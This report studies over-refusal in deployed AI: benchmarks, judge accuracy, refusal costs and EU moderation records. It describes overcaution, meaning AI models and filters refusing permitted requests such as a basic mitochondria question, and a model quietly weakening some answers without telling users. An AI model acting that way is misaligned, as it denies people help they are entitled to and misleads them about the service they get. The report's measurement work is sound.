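# Measuring over-refusal in deployed AI from moderation decisions and appeals

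## What is over-refusal, and what have moderation records to do with it?

Over-refusal happens when an AI service declines or blocks a request that its own stated rules allow. Most such services run on large language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text to write replies to whatever a user types. The companies behind these services forbid certain uses, such as help with weapons or with breaking into computers, and enforce the rules by training the models and adding filters. This enforcement misses some forbidden requests and blocks some permitted ones.

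In June 2026 the AI company Anthropic released a model called Claude Fable 5 with a filter on biology. According to the technology news site Silicon Canals, when reporters at The Verge and Business Insider tested it, a question about what mitochondria are, which any school textbook answers, went to an older, weaker model. In a hypothetical case from social media, a nurse posts a drawing that shows how to check a breast for lumps, and the platform's nudity filter removes it, even though the post is lawful and the platform's rules permit medical images.

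Neither case is much evidence of how good the filter is. Any system that handles millions of items will produce some embarrassing blocks, and a careful filter may well produce the same ones as a careless filter. In both cases, we need to know how many of the blocks were wrong, and out of what total.

Nobody outside the companies can answer this question for AI services. Online platforms have had to disclose far more. Since September 2023, an EU law, the Digital Services Act (DSA), has required large platforms to submit data on each moderation action they take in the EU to a public database. Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci (2025) examined the database's first 100 days in *The DSA Transparency Database*. Platforms also publish counts of appeals, and some estimate their own error rates. These records cover posts rather than prompts, but the arithmetic of wrongful blocking is the same for both.

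### What counts as over-refusal

Researchers define over-refusal differently. In *FalseReject*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) use the term for the needless rejection of benign instructions, and list "exaggerated safety" and "false rejection" as synonyms. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) defines it more narrowly, as denying a query that "sounds harmful but is actually benign". Read literally, that excludes the mitochondria question, which does not sound harmful. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) defines it more broadly, as any refusal of a benign task, however sensitive the material. By that definition, a model that refuses to translate a hateful leaflet is over-refusing, because translation is a harmless task.

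All of these depend on what counts as "benign", and people disagree about that. Measuring against the provider's own rules avoids some of this disagreement and matches the way platforms judge their removals. But it also lets a company lower its measured over-refusal just by writing stricter rules.

According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked because it feared that someone might use the model to develop a biological weapon. Anthropic distinguishes two kinds of blocked request. "Dual-use" requests involve knowledge that serves both medicine and weapons, and Anthropic intends to keep blocking them, including professional work in virology and toxicology. Requests in the "safety margin" are very likely harmless but are blocked out of caution, and Anthropic calls these blocks false positives. By the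 company's own description, then, blocking the mitochondria question counts as over-refusal, even though the company foresaw and accepted such blocks. A vaccine researcher blocked under the dual-use rule may lose much more, but that block is not over-refusal in this sense because it follows the rule.

### Refusals, filter blocks and bans

In a model refusal, the language model itself writes the refusal as its answer. The refusal can be indirect. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* also counts a reply as a refusal if it offers alternative suggestions without answering the question.

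A filter block comes from a classifier, a separate program that checks the request or the answer and can stop it regardless of what the main model would have written. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* describes classifiers that run on every request to two of its models, Opus 5 and Opus 5.5. They also check everything the model reads, including files and web search results, so text the user didn't type can trigger a block. The outcome depends on the classifier. A flagged virology question to Opus 5.5 falls back to a less capable model, and the user sees a notice, while an attempt to extract the model's internal reasoning is blocked outright. Anthropic describes fallbacks as blocked requests too, which seems fair, since the user asked for one service and got a lesser one. But a weaker answer is better for the user than no answer, and a single total doesn't distinguish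 between them.

Leaving out filter blocks can change the result a great deal. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, Jordan (2026) found that the provider's classifier blocked 17.4% of the harmless prompts in a test set and that Opus 5 itself refused a further 6.2%. Counting only the model's written refusals would have missed roughly three quarters of the total.

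Some restrictions are even harder to count because users never learn of them and so don't appeal. At launch, Fable 5 deliberately weakened its answers to some requests about building frontier language models without telling users. Silicon Canals reported that Anthropic said this affected about 0.03% of traffic and, after criticism, promised to make the restriction visible.

A refusal or filter block stops one request, while an account ban stops every request the person would have made afterwards, including harmless ones. A ban may follow from a single message or from hundreds. Bans therefore need to be counted separately, as a share of all accounts. "Wrongful block" is the general term for any refusal, removal or ban, on an AI service or a platform, that the provider's own rules do not justify.

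### Four outcomes and four rates

Once someone has determined whether an item broke the rules, each decision about it has one of four outcomes. Suppose an AI service receives 1,000,000 requests, and 0.5% of them, or 5,000, violate its rules. The system blocks 90% of the violating requests and mistakenly blocks 0.5% of the 995,000 acceptable ones.

| | Blocked | Allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
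| Violating | 4,500 (right blocks) | 500 (missed violations) | 5,000 |
| Acceptable | 4,975 (wrongful blocks) | 990,025 (rightly allowed) | 995,000 |
| Total | 9,475 | 990,525 | 1,000,000 |

Two of the usual rates, recall and the false positive rate, are each calculated from one row of the table. Recall is the share of violating items that the system blocks, here 4,500 out of 5,000, or 90%. The false positive rate is the share of acceptable items that it blocks, here 4,975 out of 995,000, or 0.5%.

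The other two come from the "Blocked" column. Precision is the share of blocked items that the system was right to block, 4,500 out of 9,475, or 47.5%. The false discovery rate is the share of blocked items that it was wrong to block, 4,975 out of 9,475, or 52.5%. The two always add up to 100%.

This system stops only one acceptable request in 200, yet more than half of its blocks are mistakes. Acceptable requests outnumber violating ones by 199 to 1, so even a low error rate on acceptable requests can produce more blocks than a high success rate on violating ones.

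The false positive rate of 0.5% is plausible, since deployed systems often need rates below 1%, according to *Reasoning's Razor* (2025), a study of safety classifiers. The 90% recall may be too high. At a false positive rate of 1%, one fine-tuned classifier in that study caught 40.0% of the violating items, and only 13.8% when it reasoned before deciding. With 40% recall and a 1% false positive rate, the same million requests would produce 2,000 correct blocks and 9,950 wrong ones, a false discovery rate of 83%.

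### Converting one rate into the other

Write p for the share of requests that violate the rules, R for recall and F for the false positive rate. Out of N requests, the system makes R × p × N right blocks and F × (1 − p) × N wrong ones. The false discovery rate is the wrong blocks divided by all blocks, and N cancels:

**False discovery rate = F(1 − p) / (F(1 − p) + Rp)**

*PhreshPhish* (2025), a work on detecting fraudulent websites, gives the same relation in terms of precision. For a fixed classifier, recall and the false positive rate do not depend on p, while precision drops as violations become rarer. The effect is large. Keep the system of the example exactly as it is, with 90% recall and a 0.5% false positive rate, and change only the share of violating requests:

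| Share of requests that violate the rules | False discovery rate |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.6% |
| 5% | 9.5% |
| 0.5% | 52.5% |
| 0.05% | 91.7% |

A company that wants to go the other way, from an audit of its blocks to a false positive rate, does not need to know recall if it knows B, the share of all requests that it blocks:

**False positive rate = false discovery rate × B / (1 − p)**

In the example, B is 0.9475%. Multiplying that by 52.5% and dividing by 0.995 gives the original 0.5%. Where violations are rare, 1 − p is so close to one that a rough estimate of p is enough. The company still needs a sound estimate of the false discovery rate, from a random sample of its blocks, and an accurate count of how much it blocks.

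### Why test results and removal records do not compare

A test set is a collection of prompts for which someone has decided in advance what the right treatment is. The share of the harmless prompts that a service blocks is its false positive rate. Removal records contain items that the provider has already blocked, and the share of those that a check finds were wrongly blocked is the false discovery rate. A false positive rate of 0.5% and a false discovery rate of 52.5% may describe the same system on the same day. Comparing a chatbot that blocks 5% of harmless test prompts with a platform that got 10% of its removals wrong therefore cannot show that the chatbot errs less.

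Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has published figures of both sorts. In Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), precision was more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram, so about one removal in ten was a mistake. Those mistakes were less than one in 1,000 of all the content users produced, so a critic and a spokesman could accurately quote very different error rates. The second figure is a share of all content, whereas a false positive rate is a share of acceptable content only, but the two are close because violating posts are a small minority.

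Filters for AI prompts show the same gap. *Bielik Guard* (2026), which introduced a safety filter for Polish, compared it with other filters on 3,000 random prompts from real users. Annotators judged the flagged prompts against each filter's own categories of unsafe text. Three of the filters came out as follows, with the precision figures as *Baszta* (2026), a later work on another Polish filter, repeats them:

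| Filter | Share of prompts flagged | Precision | Wrong flags as a share of all prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bielik Guard | 2.83% | 77.7% | 0.63% |
| HerBERT-PL-Guard | 6.87% | 31.6% | 4.70% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-0.6B | 19.37% | 11.4% | 17.17% |

*Bielik Guard* labels the last column "false positive rate", but the numbers work out only if false positives are divided by all 3,000 prompts rather than by the acceptable ones. The annotators reviewed only the flagged prompts, so nobody knows how many of the rest were acceptable, and recall can't be computed. The choice of denominator hardly changes the false positive rate, since Bielik Guard's 0.63% would become about 0.66% if 5% of the prompts violated the rules. The missing recall matters more, because a filter can reach high precision by flagging very little.

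The same filters can rank quite differently on test sets than on real traffic. *Baszta* used one test set in which 43.7% of the items were harmful and another in which all of them were. A filter that flags many items scores well on such sets but badly on real traffic, so *Baszta* warns against assuming that a ranking on one holds for the other.

The formula corrects for the share of violating requests, but not for a test set whose harmless prompts are unusually hard, because that makes F itself inaccurate. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (Ho, Khushu and Raza, 2026) makes this point about fraud detection, where testing on deliberately difficult harmless cases can overstate wrongful blocking on ordinary traffic. Zhang and colleagues compiled figures for language models showing that the same models rejected on average 6.2% of the prompts in one collection and 40.5% in another, though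 both collections consist of prompts meant to look harmful but be harmless. Neither figure can be used as the false positive rate on what people actually ask.

Appeal records have a different weakness, which is that the users who appeal are not a random sample of those whose posts were removed. Appeals against removals bear on the false discovery rate (the share of all blocks that were wrong) because they concern items the platform has already blocked. But the reversal rate (the share of decided appeals that wholly or partly overturned the original decision) may be well above or below the false discovery rate.

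### The chain of records under the DSA

The DSA requires records at several stages of a moderation decision. When a provider restricts a user's content or account, Article 17 requires a statement of reasons, a notice that tells the user what the provider did and why. Under Article 24(5), platforms file a copy in the European Commission's public *DSA Transparency Database*, which showed about 3.8 billion statements for a six-month period in 2026. A user who disagrees can make an internal complaint to the platform under Article 20 or go to a dispute body, an independent organisation certified under Article 21 to review platform decisions, though its rulings do not bind the platform. Periodic reports under Article 15 give totals, including removals, appeals and the use of automation, as Trujillo and colleagues outline. Very large platforms, those with more than 45 million users in the EU, publish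 theirs every six months. The database covers only restrictions, so it omits posts that platforms left alone, and the total needed to calculate a false positive rate has to come from another source.

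## How is over-refusal measured now?

AI services have no counterpart to the DSA database, so researchers mostly measure over-refusal with their own prompts. They collect harmless requests that look harmful, send each one to a model, and have a judge, usually another language model, label every reply as an answer or a refusal. Every refusal counts as a mistake, so the share of refusals is the model's false positive rate on that collection.

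### From XSTest to FalseReject

*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) identifies XSTest, from 2023, as the first test set dedicated to over-refusal. XSTest has 250 handwritten safe prompts, including one about how to kill a Python process, where "kill" means to stop a running program. It also has 200 unsafe prompts, so a model can't look good by answering everything. OR-Bench followed in 2024 with 80,000 prompts written by a language model, including a hard set of more than 1,000 chosen to draw refusals from at least three models.

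To make *FalseReject* (2025) more difficult, Zhang and colleagues set language models against each other. A generator model takes people, places, objects and concepts from known toxic prompts and writes a request that sounds dangerous but isn't. A discriminator model judges whether the request is really unsafe, and the generator revises it in response. Each draft then goes to a pool of other models and is kept only if at least one refuses it. A final model checks that the remaining prompts are harmless. This produced 16,000 prompts in 44 categories. Human annotators picked about 1,100 for the test, keeping prompts that seemed sensitive but that a model could safely answer given enough context.

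Of the 29 models in the original 2025 comparison, DeepSeek-R1 complied most often, with 87.5% of the prompts, while GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with fewer than half. Size didn't help: a Llama model with 1 billion parameters complied with 78.4% and one with 405 billion with 56.3%. In August 2026 Jordan ran newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google on all three sets, sending each prompt once and counting a refusal only when two judge models agreed. The table gives the share of prompts that each model refused in its own words:

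| Model | XSTest | OR-Bench hard set | FalseReject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 6.2% | 15.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.6% | 32.8% | 45.2% |
| GPT-5.6 sol | 0.8% | 9.9% | 26.3% |
| GPT-5 mini | 2.8% | 25.9% | 36.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.4% | 19.3% | 27.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.4% | 7.0% | 15.2% |

Current models score nearly the same on XSTest, but their scores still differ on FalseReject. The table understates Opus 5's over-refusal because it leaves out filter blocks, which Jordan found made up most of that model's total on the OR-Bench hard set.

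A model that never refuses gets the best possible over-refusal score, so a low score doesn't show good judgement. Weidener and colleagues wrote 47 sets of three biology prompts that ask for the same kind of protein-design task and differ mainly in the target. The three targets might be an ordinary human protein, a protein from the tuberculosis bacterium, and a toxin under strict US controls. On these 141 prompts, the refusal rates of 19 models ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%. Grok 4.20 ranked seventh by refusal rate but was the best at separating the risk levels, measured as recall minus the false positive rate. Three models failed to refuse even a separate group of prompts that any model should refuse.

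### What the judge counts as a refusal

Early studies counted refusals by searching replies for phrases such as "I'm sorry", which can overcount or undercount them. Across all the prompts in Jordan's screening, phrase matching gave GPT-5 mini a refusal rate of 32.8%, compared with 20.9% from the judges, because the model often opens with a refusal phrase and then answers. Opus 5 tends to refuse in a conversational tone, and phrase matching gave it a rate of 7.0%, compared with 11.5% from the judges.

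Trained judges classify replies more accurately than phrase matching does. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared WildGuard, a widely used judge, with three human annotators on replies to XSTest. Where the annotators agreed with each other, WildGuard matched them 96.3% of the time and phrase matching 90.0%. Over all the replies, including those the annotators disagreed on, WildGuard matched the majority 89.5% of the time. The replies that were difficult to classify were those that partly complied.

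Test designers disagree about whether a partial answer is a refusal. *WildGuard* (2024) counts a reply as a refusal if it helps with part of a request and declines the rest. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) counts a reply that addresses only part of the request as an answer. Zhang and colleagues calculate one score that counts only full compliance and another that also credits safe partial answers. For the Phi-4 models, the two scores differ by roughly 30 to 40 percentage points, more than the gap between many of the models compared.

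Small judging errors matter most when refusals are rare. Suppose a model refuses 2% of prompts, and the judge identifies all of those refusals but also labels 2% of ordinary answers as refusals. The measured rate will be about 4%, twice the true rate.

### When people dispute the "harmless" label

The judge decides only whether the model refused. The label that the test's creators gave the prompt determines whether the refusal counts as wrong, and other people often disagree with the label.

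In *ORFUZZ*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), a different group from the creators of FalseReject, asked 20 volunteers to judge a random tenth of several test sets, along with replies from five small open models. For each of 2,500 pairs of prompt and reply, the volunteers said whether the prompt was toxic and whether the model had refused it. They classed about half of the supposedly harmless prompts from OR-Bench's hard set as toxic. One of these was a question about how to express controversial opinions online "while avoiding detection", which nearly all of them called toxic. They also disagreed with each other, splitting evenly on a request for help making a convincing replica of a university degree "for a prop or display", which some suspected was meant for fraud.

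This changes the measured rate a good deal. In the table below, the first column of figures gives the average share of volunteers who saw a refusal, which is roughly the score a model would get if all the labels were right. The second column counts only refusals of prompts that most volunteers called harmless, as a share of all prompts. The third divides those refusals by the number of harmless prompts, assumed to be 49% of the sample.

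| Model | Apparent refusals | Refusals of harmless prompts, share of all prompts | Refusals of harmless prompts, share of harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 | 76% | 32.1% | about 65% |
| Llama-3.1 | 58% | 13.4% | about 27% |
| Phi-3.5 | 41% | 14.2% | about 29% |
| Qwen2.5 | 31% | 5.2% | about 11% |
| Mistral-v0.3 | 18% | 0.8% | about 2% |

Llama-3.1 looks much worse than Phi-3.5 with the original labels, but about equal to it with the volunteers' labels. The exact figures are unreliable because the sample is small and the volunteers used their own sense of what is toxic, but wrong labels clearly inflate some models' scores by a larger factor than others'.

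Hard test sets are especially prone to this problem, because choosing prompts that models refuse also selects prompts that deserve refusal. Suppose 5% of a supposedly harmless collection is harmful, and models refuse 80% of the harmful prompts and 5% of the harmless ones. Out of 10,000 prompts, they would refuse 400 harmful and 475 harmless ones, so a hard set made from the refused prompts would be 46% harmful. FalseReject selects prompts in a similar way. Its human check should remove many of the harmful prompts, but people can disagree about whether a prompt is "safely answerable given enough context".

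More volunteers wouldn't fully solve this, because a public test set gives each prompt the same label for every provider, even though providers' rules differ. The toxin prompts in *RefusalBench*, for example, are research tasks. A biologist may well see a refusal as a mistake, but it could be correct under Anthropic's dual-use rule for Fable 5.

### Why a test score is not a rate in real use

Even with perfect labels, a benchmark score would depend on how hard the designers tried to provoke refusals. Zhang, Wang and colleagues built their own test set by automatically searching for prompts that models wrongly refuse. Ten models refused an average of 63.6% of these prompts.

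Ordinary questions produce very different results. In *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026), three of the four models refused 0.0% to 0.4% of questions in the text-based sets. Fable 5 refused so many that its raw scores ranked last on several sets, though it led on the questions it answered. It missed 258 questions on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, including 215 that all three other models answered correctly. A test like this can reveal an overly broad filter without trick prompts, but it doesn't give a rate for real use either, because most people don't use a chatbot to sit medical exams.

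Test prompts are also usually sent alone, whereas a deployed model often works under a system prompt, the instructions an app's developer places before the user's message. Weidener and colleagues retested five models on 36 of their prompts with four different system prompts. Refusal rates varied by at most 6.7 percentage points for the Anthropic models and by 26.7 to 86.7 points for the others. Telling a model to adopt a social identity can also affect refusals. In *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025), a mid-sized Gemma 2 model given such instructions wrongly refused 13.2% of the prompts in a task about offensiveness, while one small Llama model refused none.

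Earlier turns in a conversation also affect refusals. *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents* (2026) placed examples of refusals before ordinary tasks. Llama-3.1-8B refused none of the tasks with no examples and 14.8% after 20, while Qwen3-30B-A3B stayed below 1%. Justified refusals early in a conversation may therefore lead to unjustified ones later, at least in some models, which single-prompt tests can't detect.

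Real users can also try again after a refusal. Jordan took prompts that a model had refused, removed the clearly harmful ones, and sent the rest four more times. Between 1.9% and 15.0% of these prompts got both refusals and answers, depending on the model. Under looser rules for handling disagreement between the judges, the share rose to between 21.8% and 34.5%. A user who gets an answer on the second try has lost much less than one who never gets an answer, but a test that sends each prompt once scores both cases the same.

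Scores also go out of date quickly. *BioTIER* (2026) retested four models within weeks on questions about high-risk biology. Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusal rate rose by 28 percentage points, GPT-5.5's fell by 15, and only Claude Opus 4.8's held steady. Models should refuse these questions, so the shifts aren't changes in over-refusal, but they show how fast refusal behaviour can change under the same model name.

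### Refusals in public conversation logs

Logs of real conversations avoid the problem of chosen prompts, and two large collections are open to researchers. WildChat comes from a free chatbot that ran OpenAI's models. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) describes its original release as holding 1,039,785 conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. A later release extends to July 2025. LMSYS-Chat-1M contains conversations from April to August 2023 on a public demo where people could choose among many models.

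*User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) found that refusals made up about 2.5% of sampled replies in LMSYS-Chat-1M and fewer than 1% in WildChat.

Reflection AI tested its model, Beam, on its own set of harmless requests, including grey-area ones, and on 100,000 WildChat prompts, which stood in for real traffic. Beam failed on 18.5% of the harmless requests and refused 2.3% of the WildChat prompts. Nobody labelled the WildChat refusals as right or wrong, but they still give an upper limit on the false positive rate. If every refusal was a mistake and 5% of the prompts broke the rules, the rate would be 2.3% divided by 0.95, or about 2.4%. The failure rate on the harmless requests is nearly eight times that. The 2.4% limit applies only to requests like those in WildChat, and only if the judge caught nearly all the refusals. The true rate could be far below it.

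Many refusals in the logs also have nothing to do with safety. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) examined 450 WildChat conversations in which people had misunderstood what a coding assistant could do. The model openly refused in 138 of them (30.7%), typically by explaining that a language model can't do the task. The sample contains only misunderstandings, so this share doesn't apply to coding conversations in general. Anyone counting over-refusals in a log would first have to separate refusals of tasks the model can't do from refusals of tasks it can do, and a model may say it can't do a task when it is able to but declines.

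None of these studies judged whether the refusals they counted were justified. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions*, which examined 100,000 WildChat conversations for failures, left out those that began with an immediate refusal and those that WildChat had tagged as adversarial or explicit. These exclusions made sense for its purpose, but they removed much of the material a study of over-refusal would need.

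### What a refusal costs: the RAW method

*RAW* (Kireyev, 2026) measures whether a refusal drives the user away, rather than whether it was justified. People who send risky prompts may be more likely to leave whatever the model does, so simply comparing how often people write again after a refusal and after an answer could overstate the effect of refusing. For one model, Koala-13b, the gap was 21 percentage points before adjusting for the prompts and about 3 afterwards, too small to distinguish from zero.

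The method relies on language models choosing their words partly at random, so a model can refuse a prompt one time and answer it the next. In one log of GPT-4 Turbo, ten conversations open with the same request, for a story based on the film *Encanto* in which a character hypnotises her cousin into acting like a dog. The model refused nine times and answered once. Because the prompts were identical, chance largely decided which conversations got the refusal, much as in a randomised experiment.

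Kireyev records whether the model's first reply was a refusal and whether the user then wrote again. An embedding, a list of 1,024 numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together, represents the content of the prompt, and an automatic moderation tool adds a risk score. The analysis keeps only prompts with a risk score above 0.01, where most of the refusals are. For each refused conversation, let Y₁ be 1 if the user writes again after the refusal and 0 if not, and let Y₀ be the same for the answer the user might have received instead. The quantity of interest is:

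**Effect of refusal = average of (Y₁ − Y₀) over the refused conversations**

The log doesn't record Y₀ for a refused conversation, so a statistical model uses similar answered conversations to estimate how likely the user would have been to continue if the model had answered. For the *Encanto* request, the estimate is 29.3%. In one of the refused conversations the user left, so the outcome was 0, which is 29.3 points below the estimate. The method averages these differences over the refused conversations, then uses the answered ones to correct errors in the predictions, giving more weight to prompts that the model was likely to refuse. For this log of 36,410 conversations, the result is a loss of 13.4 percentage points. Three other estimates, including one that pairs near-identical prompts, serve as checks.

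Kireyev analysed 354,127 conversations with 15 models, in 19 combinations of model and log. Thirteen of these had enough data for a precise estimate. In seven of those thirteen, a refusal lowered the share of users who wrote again by 3 to 17 percentage points, and in the other six it had no distinguishable effect. The effect also depends on who is using the model. For the same version of GPT-4o, a refusal lowered the share by 7.6 points in a general sample of WildChat and by 2.9 points in a sample of only risky prompts.

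Users who stay after a refusal aren't necessarily satisfied, though. Of the non-empty messages from users who wrote again, 58% repeated or rephrased the request, and another 20% tried to get around the refusal, for example with role-play. The estimates may therefore understate users' dissatisfaction with refusals.

The logs also run only from April 2023 to July 2025, so they contain none of the models in Jordan's 2026 comparison. The two sites attracted enthusiasts and people testing the models. The analysis covers only conversations that began in English, and it assumes that the embedding and risk score capture everything about a prompt that affects both the refusal and the user's next step. A well-disguised attempt to get around the rules could violate that assumption.

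The larger limitation for measuring over-refusal is that users may leave as readily after a justified refusal as after a wrongful one. Identical prompts give some evidence of mistakes. The model refused nine of the ten identical *Encanto* requests and answered one, so whether the rules allow or forbid the request, it made at least one error in ten. The log doesn't show whether the errors were the nine refusals or the one answer, and it would reveal even less about a model that always treated the same prompt the same way. Llama-2-13b-chat refused 68% of its risky prompts, which left too few comparable answers for a precise estimate. A filter that blocked the same harmless question every time would leave no answered copies to compare.

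## What do the EU's statements of reasons record, and can they reveal mistakes?

For every restriction, the platform reports to the DSA Transparency Database which rule it applied and how it found the item, but leaves out the item itself. Chat logs, by contrast, contain users' requests and the model's replies, but not the rule behind a refusal.

### One record, field by field

Take the hypothetical nurse from earlier, whose drawing of a breast check fell foul of a platform's nudity filter. Under the format in the European Commission's *API and Schema*, in force since July 2025, the platform's record of that removal could look like this:

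| Field | Entry for the nurse's drawing | Other possible entries |
|---|---|---|
| Restriction | Removal of content | Demotion, age limit, warning label, stopped payments, suspended account |
| Ground | Incompatible with terms and conditions | Illegal content |
| Category | Other violation of provider's terms and conditions | 15 others, such as violence or scams |
| Keyword (optional) | Nudity | Several dozen others |
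| Content type | Image | Text, video, audio, product, app, synthetic media, other |
| Source | Own voluntary initiative | A notice from a user, a trusted flagger or someone else |
| Automated detection | Yes | No |
| Automated decision | Fully automated | Partially automated, not automated |
| Dates | Posted 3 March, removed 3 March | An end date, if the restriction is temporary |

A trusted flagger is an organisation that a national regulator has recognised as expert in spotting illegal content. The platform also lists the countries where the restriction applies and gives the record its own identifier.

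If the same filter had removed a pornographic photo that day, every entry in the table could be identical. Only the free-text fields might distinguish the two cases. In those fields, the platform must describe the facts it relied on (up to 5,000 characters) and explain why the content broke its terms (up to 2,000 characters). If it wrote "drawing of a bare breast with arrows and medical captions", a reader would suspect a mistake.

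The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that the database doesn't contain the moderated content and that platforms must remove personal data before filing. A record can show nothing about the user except whether the account was private or business, and that field is optional. The public copy also omits the information on how to appeal, which the Commission considers relevant only to the person affected.

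If the nurse complained and the platform restored the drawing, the current format would also have no field for that outcome. The documentation covers how to create a record and how to check whether an identifier is already in use, but not how to add the outcome of an appeal, and the system rejects a second record with the same identifier. An end date can mark when a suspension runs out, but it doesn't show whether the penalty expired or the platform withdrew it as mistaken. The list of searchable fields in the European Commission's *Research API*, a tool for querying the database, has no outcome field either.

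### How big the database is, and what fills it

According to the European Commission, 367 platforms filed the 3.8 billion statements, at a rate of about 21 million a day, and marked 43% of the decisions as fully automated.

Many of the records have little to do with anyone's speech. Trujillo and colleagues (2025) attributed more than a billion of the 1.49 billion statements filed in the first 100 days to Google Shopping. In a sample from November 2023, the most common reason Google Shopping gave was promotional text laid over a product picture. An average across the whole database would therefore mostly describe product listings, so most researchers study only eight large social platforms: Facebook, Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, Snapchat, TikTok, X and YouTube.

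*Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) reports that those eight platforms filed 630 million statements in the second half of 2025. Facebook, TikTok and Pinterest accounted for 83% of them. Pinterest filed about two statements for each of its monthly users in the EU, and X filed about one for every 300. This ratio depends on what people post, how strict the platform's rules are, how completely it reports and how often it errs, so on its own it can't show that Pinterest blocks too much or X too little.

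Individual records disappear from the search tool after 180 days and from the public downloads after 18 months, when the Commission moves them to internal storage. After that, the public can see only aggregate statistics, which remain on the dashboard for five years.

### What researchers found in the first months

Drolsbach and Pröllochs (2023), in *Content Moderation on Social Media in the EU*, analysed 156 million statements from the database's first two months. TikTok reported more than 350 times as many moderation decisions per user as X. X attributed all of its restrictions to illegal content, while each of the other platforms attributed more than 99% to violations of its own terms. It seems unlikely that X's users broke the law but hardly ever broke X's rules, and Drolsbach and Pröllochs concluded that the platforms were interpreting the same duties differently.

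A second study, *Automated Transparency* (Kaushal, van de Kerkhof and colleagues, 2024), looked at what platforms wrote in the free-text fields. It covered 131 million statements from ten days in November 2023, including those from shops, app stores and booking sites as well as social media. In 99.8% of the statements, the platform cited its own terms rather than the law. Whether a removal was wrongful therefore nearly always depends on the platform's own rules, just as whether an AI over-refused depends on its provider's rules.

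To tell whether a decision was a mistake, a reader would need to know which rule the platform applied and why. Kaushal and colleagues found that Facebook gave the same ground for every restriction under its terms, a violation of "sections 3.2". Google Shopping used one standard text to describe the facts in 99.5% of its statements. In 98.5% of its statements, TikTok described the facts only by writing that the decision followed an investigation on its own initiative. Unlike these platforms, AliExpress gave specific reasons. It told one seller, for example, that a product looked too much like another brand's logo, which someone with the listing in front of them could check.

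Trujillo and colleagues (2025) compared 353 million statements from the database's first 100 days with the platforms' periodic reports. TikTok reported that 45% of its removals of non-advertising content were automated, but the share in the database was 95%. X reported about 2.05 million actions in 54 days but filed only 466,400 statements in the full 100 days. It also reported using automation for 74.3% of its actions against accounts, yet none of its statements mentioned automation.

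Some mistakes were more innocent, such as Snapchat attributing a few hundred restrictions to trusted flaggers before any regulator had appointed one. This apparently happened because Snapchat runs its own programme with the same name. These early comparisons were also rough, because the periodic reports covered different dates from the database and each platform formatted its report differently.

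### The mismatches in 2025

Since July 2025, the Commission has required platforms to use a common template for their periodic reports, and it has changed the database's categories to match, so that excuse no longer applies. Trujillo and colleagues (2026) compared the first reports in the new template with the database for the same six months. The table shows restrictions that the platforms imposed on their own initiative for breaches of their terms, which should be the same in both sources.

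| Platform | Actions in the database (millions) | Actions in the periodic report (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.87 | 171.81 |
| Instagram | 53.09 | 55.92 |
| Pinterest | 168.57 | 184.34 |
| TikTok | 169.18 | 258.69 |
| LinkedIn | 0.15 | 4.01 |
| Snapchat | 0.69 | 19.79 |
| X | none | 20.87 |
| YouTube, user content | 0.17 | 29.95 |
| YouTube, advertisements | 48.98 | 48.25 |

The periodic reports and the database give numbers of actions within 10% of each other for Facebook, Instagram, Pinterest, and YouTube's advertisements. For YouTube's user content, the periodic report has more than 170 times as many actions as the database, and for Snapchat nearly 29 times as many. X has no entry because it still files statements only about illegal content, so there are no public records of its 20.87 million actions under its own rules.

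Mislabelling can explain only a little of this. Snapchat attributed 1.76 million statements to notices of illegal content, while its periodic report has 2,961 such actions, so it may well have put ordinary restrictions under the wrong heading. But Snapchat filed only 2.45 million statements of any kind, about an eighth of the own-initiative actions in its report. YouTube also filed too few. It filed 51.88 million statements in total, but at most 2.9 million could concern user content after subtracting its own-initiative advertising actions, compared with nearly 30 million in the report.

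Trujillo and colleagues suspect that platforms produce the two sets of figures through partly separate processes. X's scores fit that explanation, since it ranked worst of the eight platforms for its database records and joint best for its periodic report. The periodic reports may not always be right, but where the two figures differ by a factor of 29, at least one can't be relied on as a total.

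An estimated error rate depends heavily on which total is used. If an auditor found that 20,000 of Snapchat's own-initiative actions were mistakes, that would be 2.9% of the actions in the database but only 0.1% of those in the periodic report.

### Automation and late filing

X marked nearly all its statements in the second half of 2025 as involving no automation, just as it had in 2023. Nearly all also listed the same date for the content's appearance and its removal. Trujillo and colleagues call this combination implausible because people would have had to find and judge practically every item within a day, and because X's periodic report includes accuracy figures for its automated systems.

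Other platforms use the field more defensibly, but their figures are no easier to compare. Facebook and Instagram describe extensive automated moderation in their reports, yet didn't mark a single statement as fully automated. The 2025 study suggested that Meta may count people's later checks of its systems' accuracy as human involvement. Pinterest marked 99% of its decisions as partially automated but reported very high levels of full automation elsewhere. TikTok marked 91% as fully automated. The Commission's overall figure of 43% in effect combines decisions that platforms classified by different standards.

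The DSA also requires platforms to file statements "without undue delay". LinkedIn and Snapchat generally filed on the day of the decision and YouTube a day later. TikTok filed nothing on 36 days of the six months, and its median delay was 17.6 days. X filed almost nothing for the first 56 days and then worked through a backlog, with a median delay of 30.9 days. Counting X's statements by filing date would therefore suggest that it almost stopped moderating in July and then became busy, although the change was mostly in when it filed. Each record also gives the date the restriction began, which is safer to use if the researcher waits long enough for late records to arrive.

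### What the records can support

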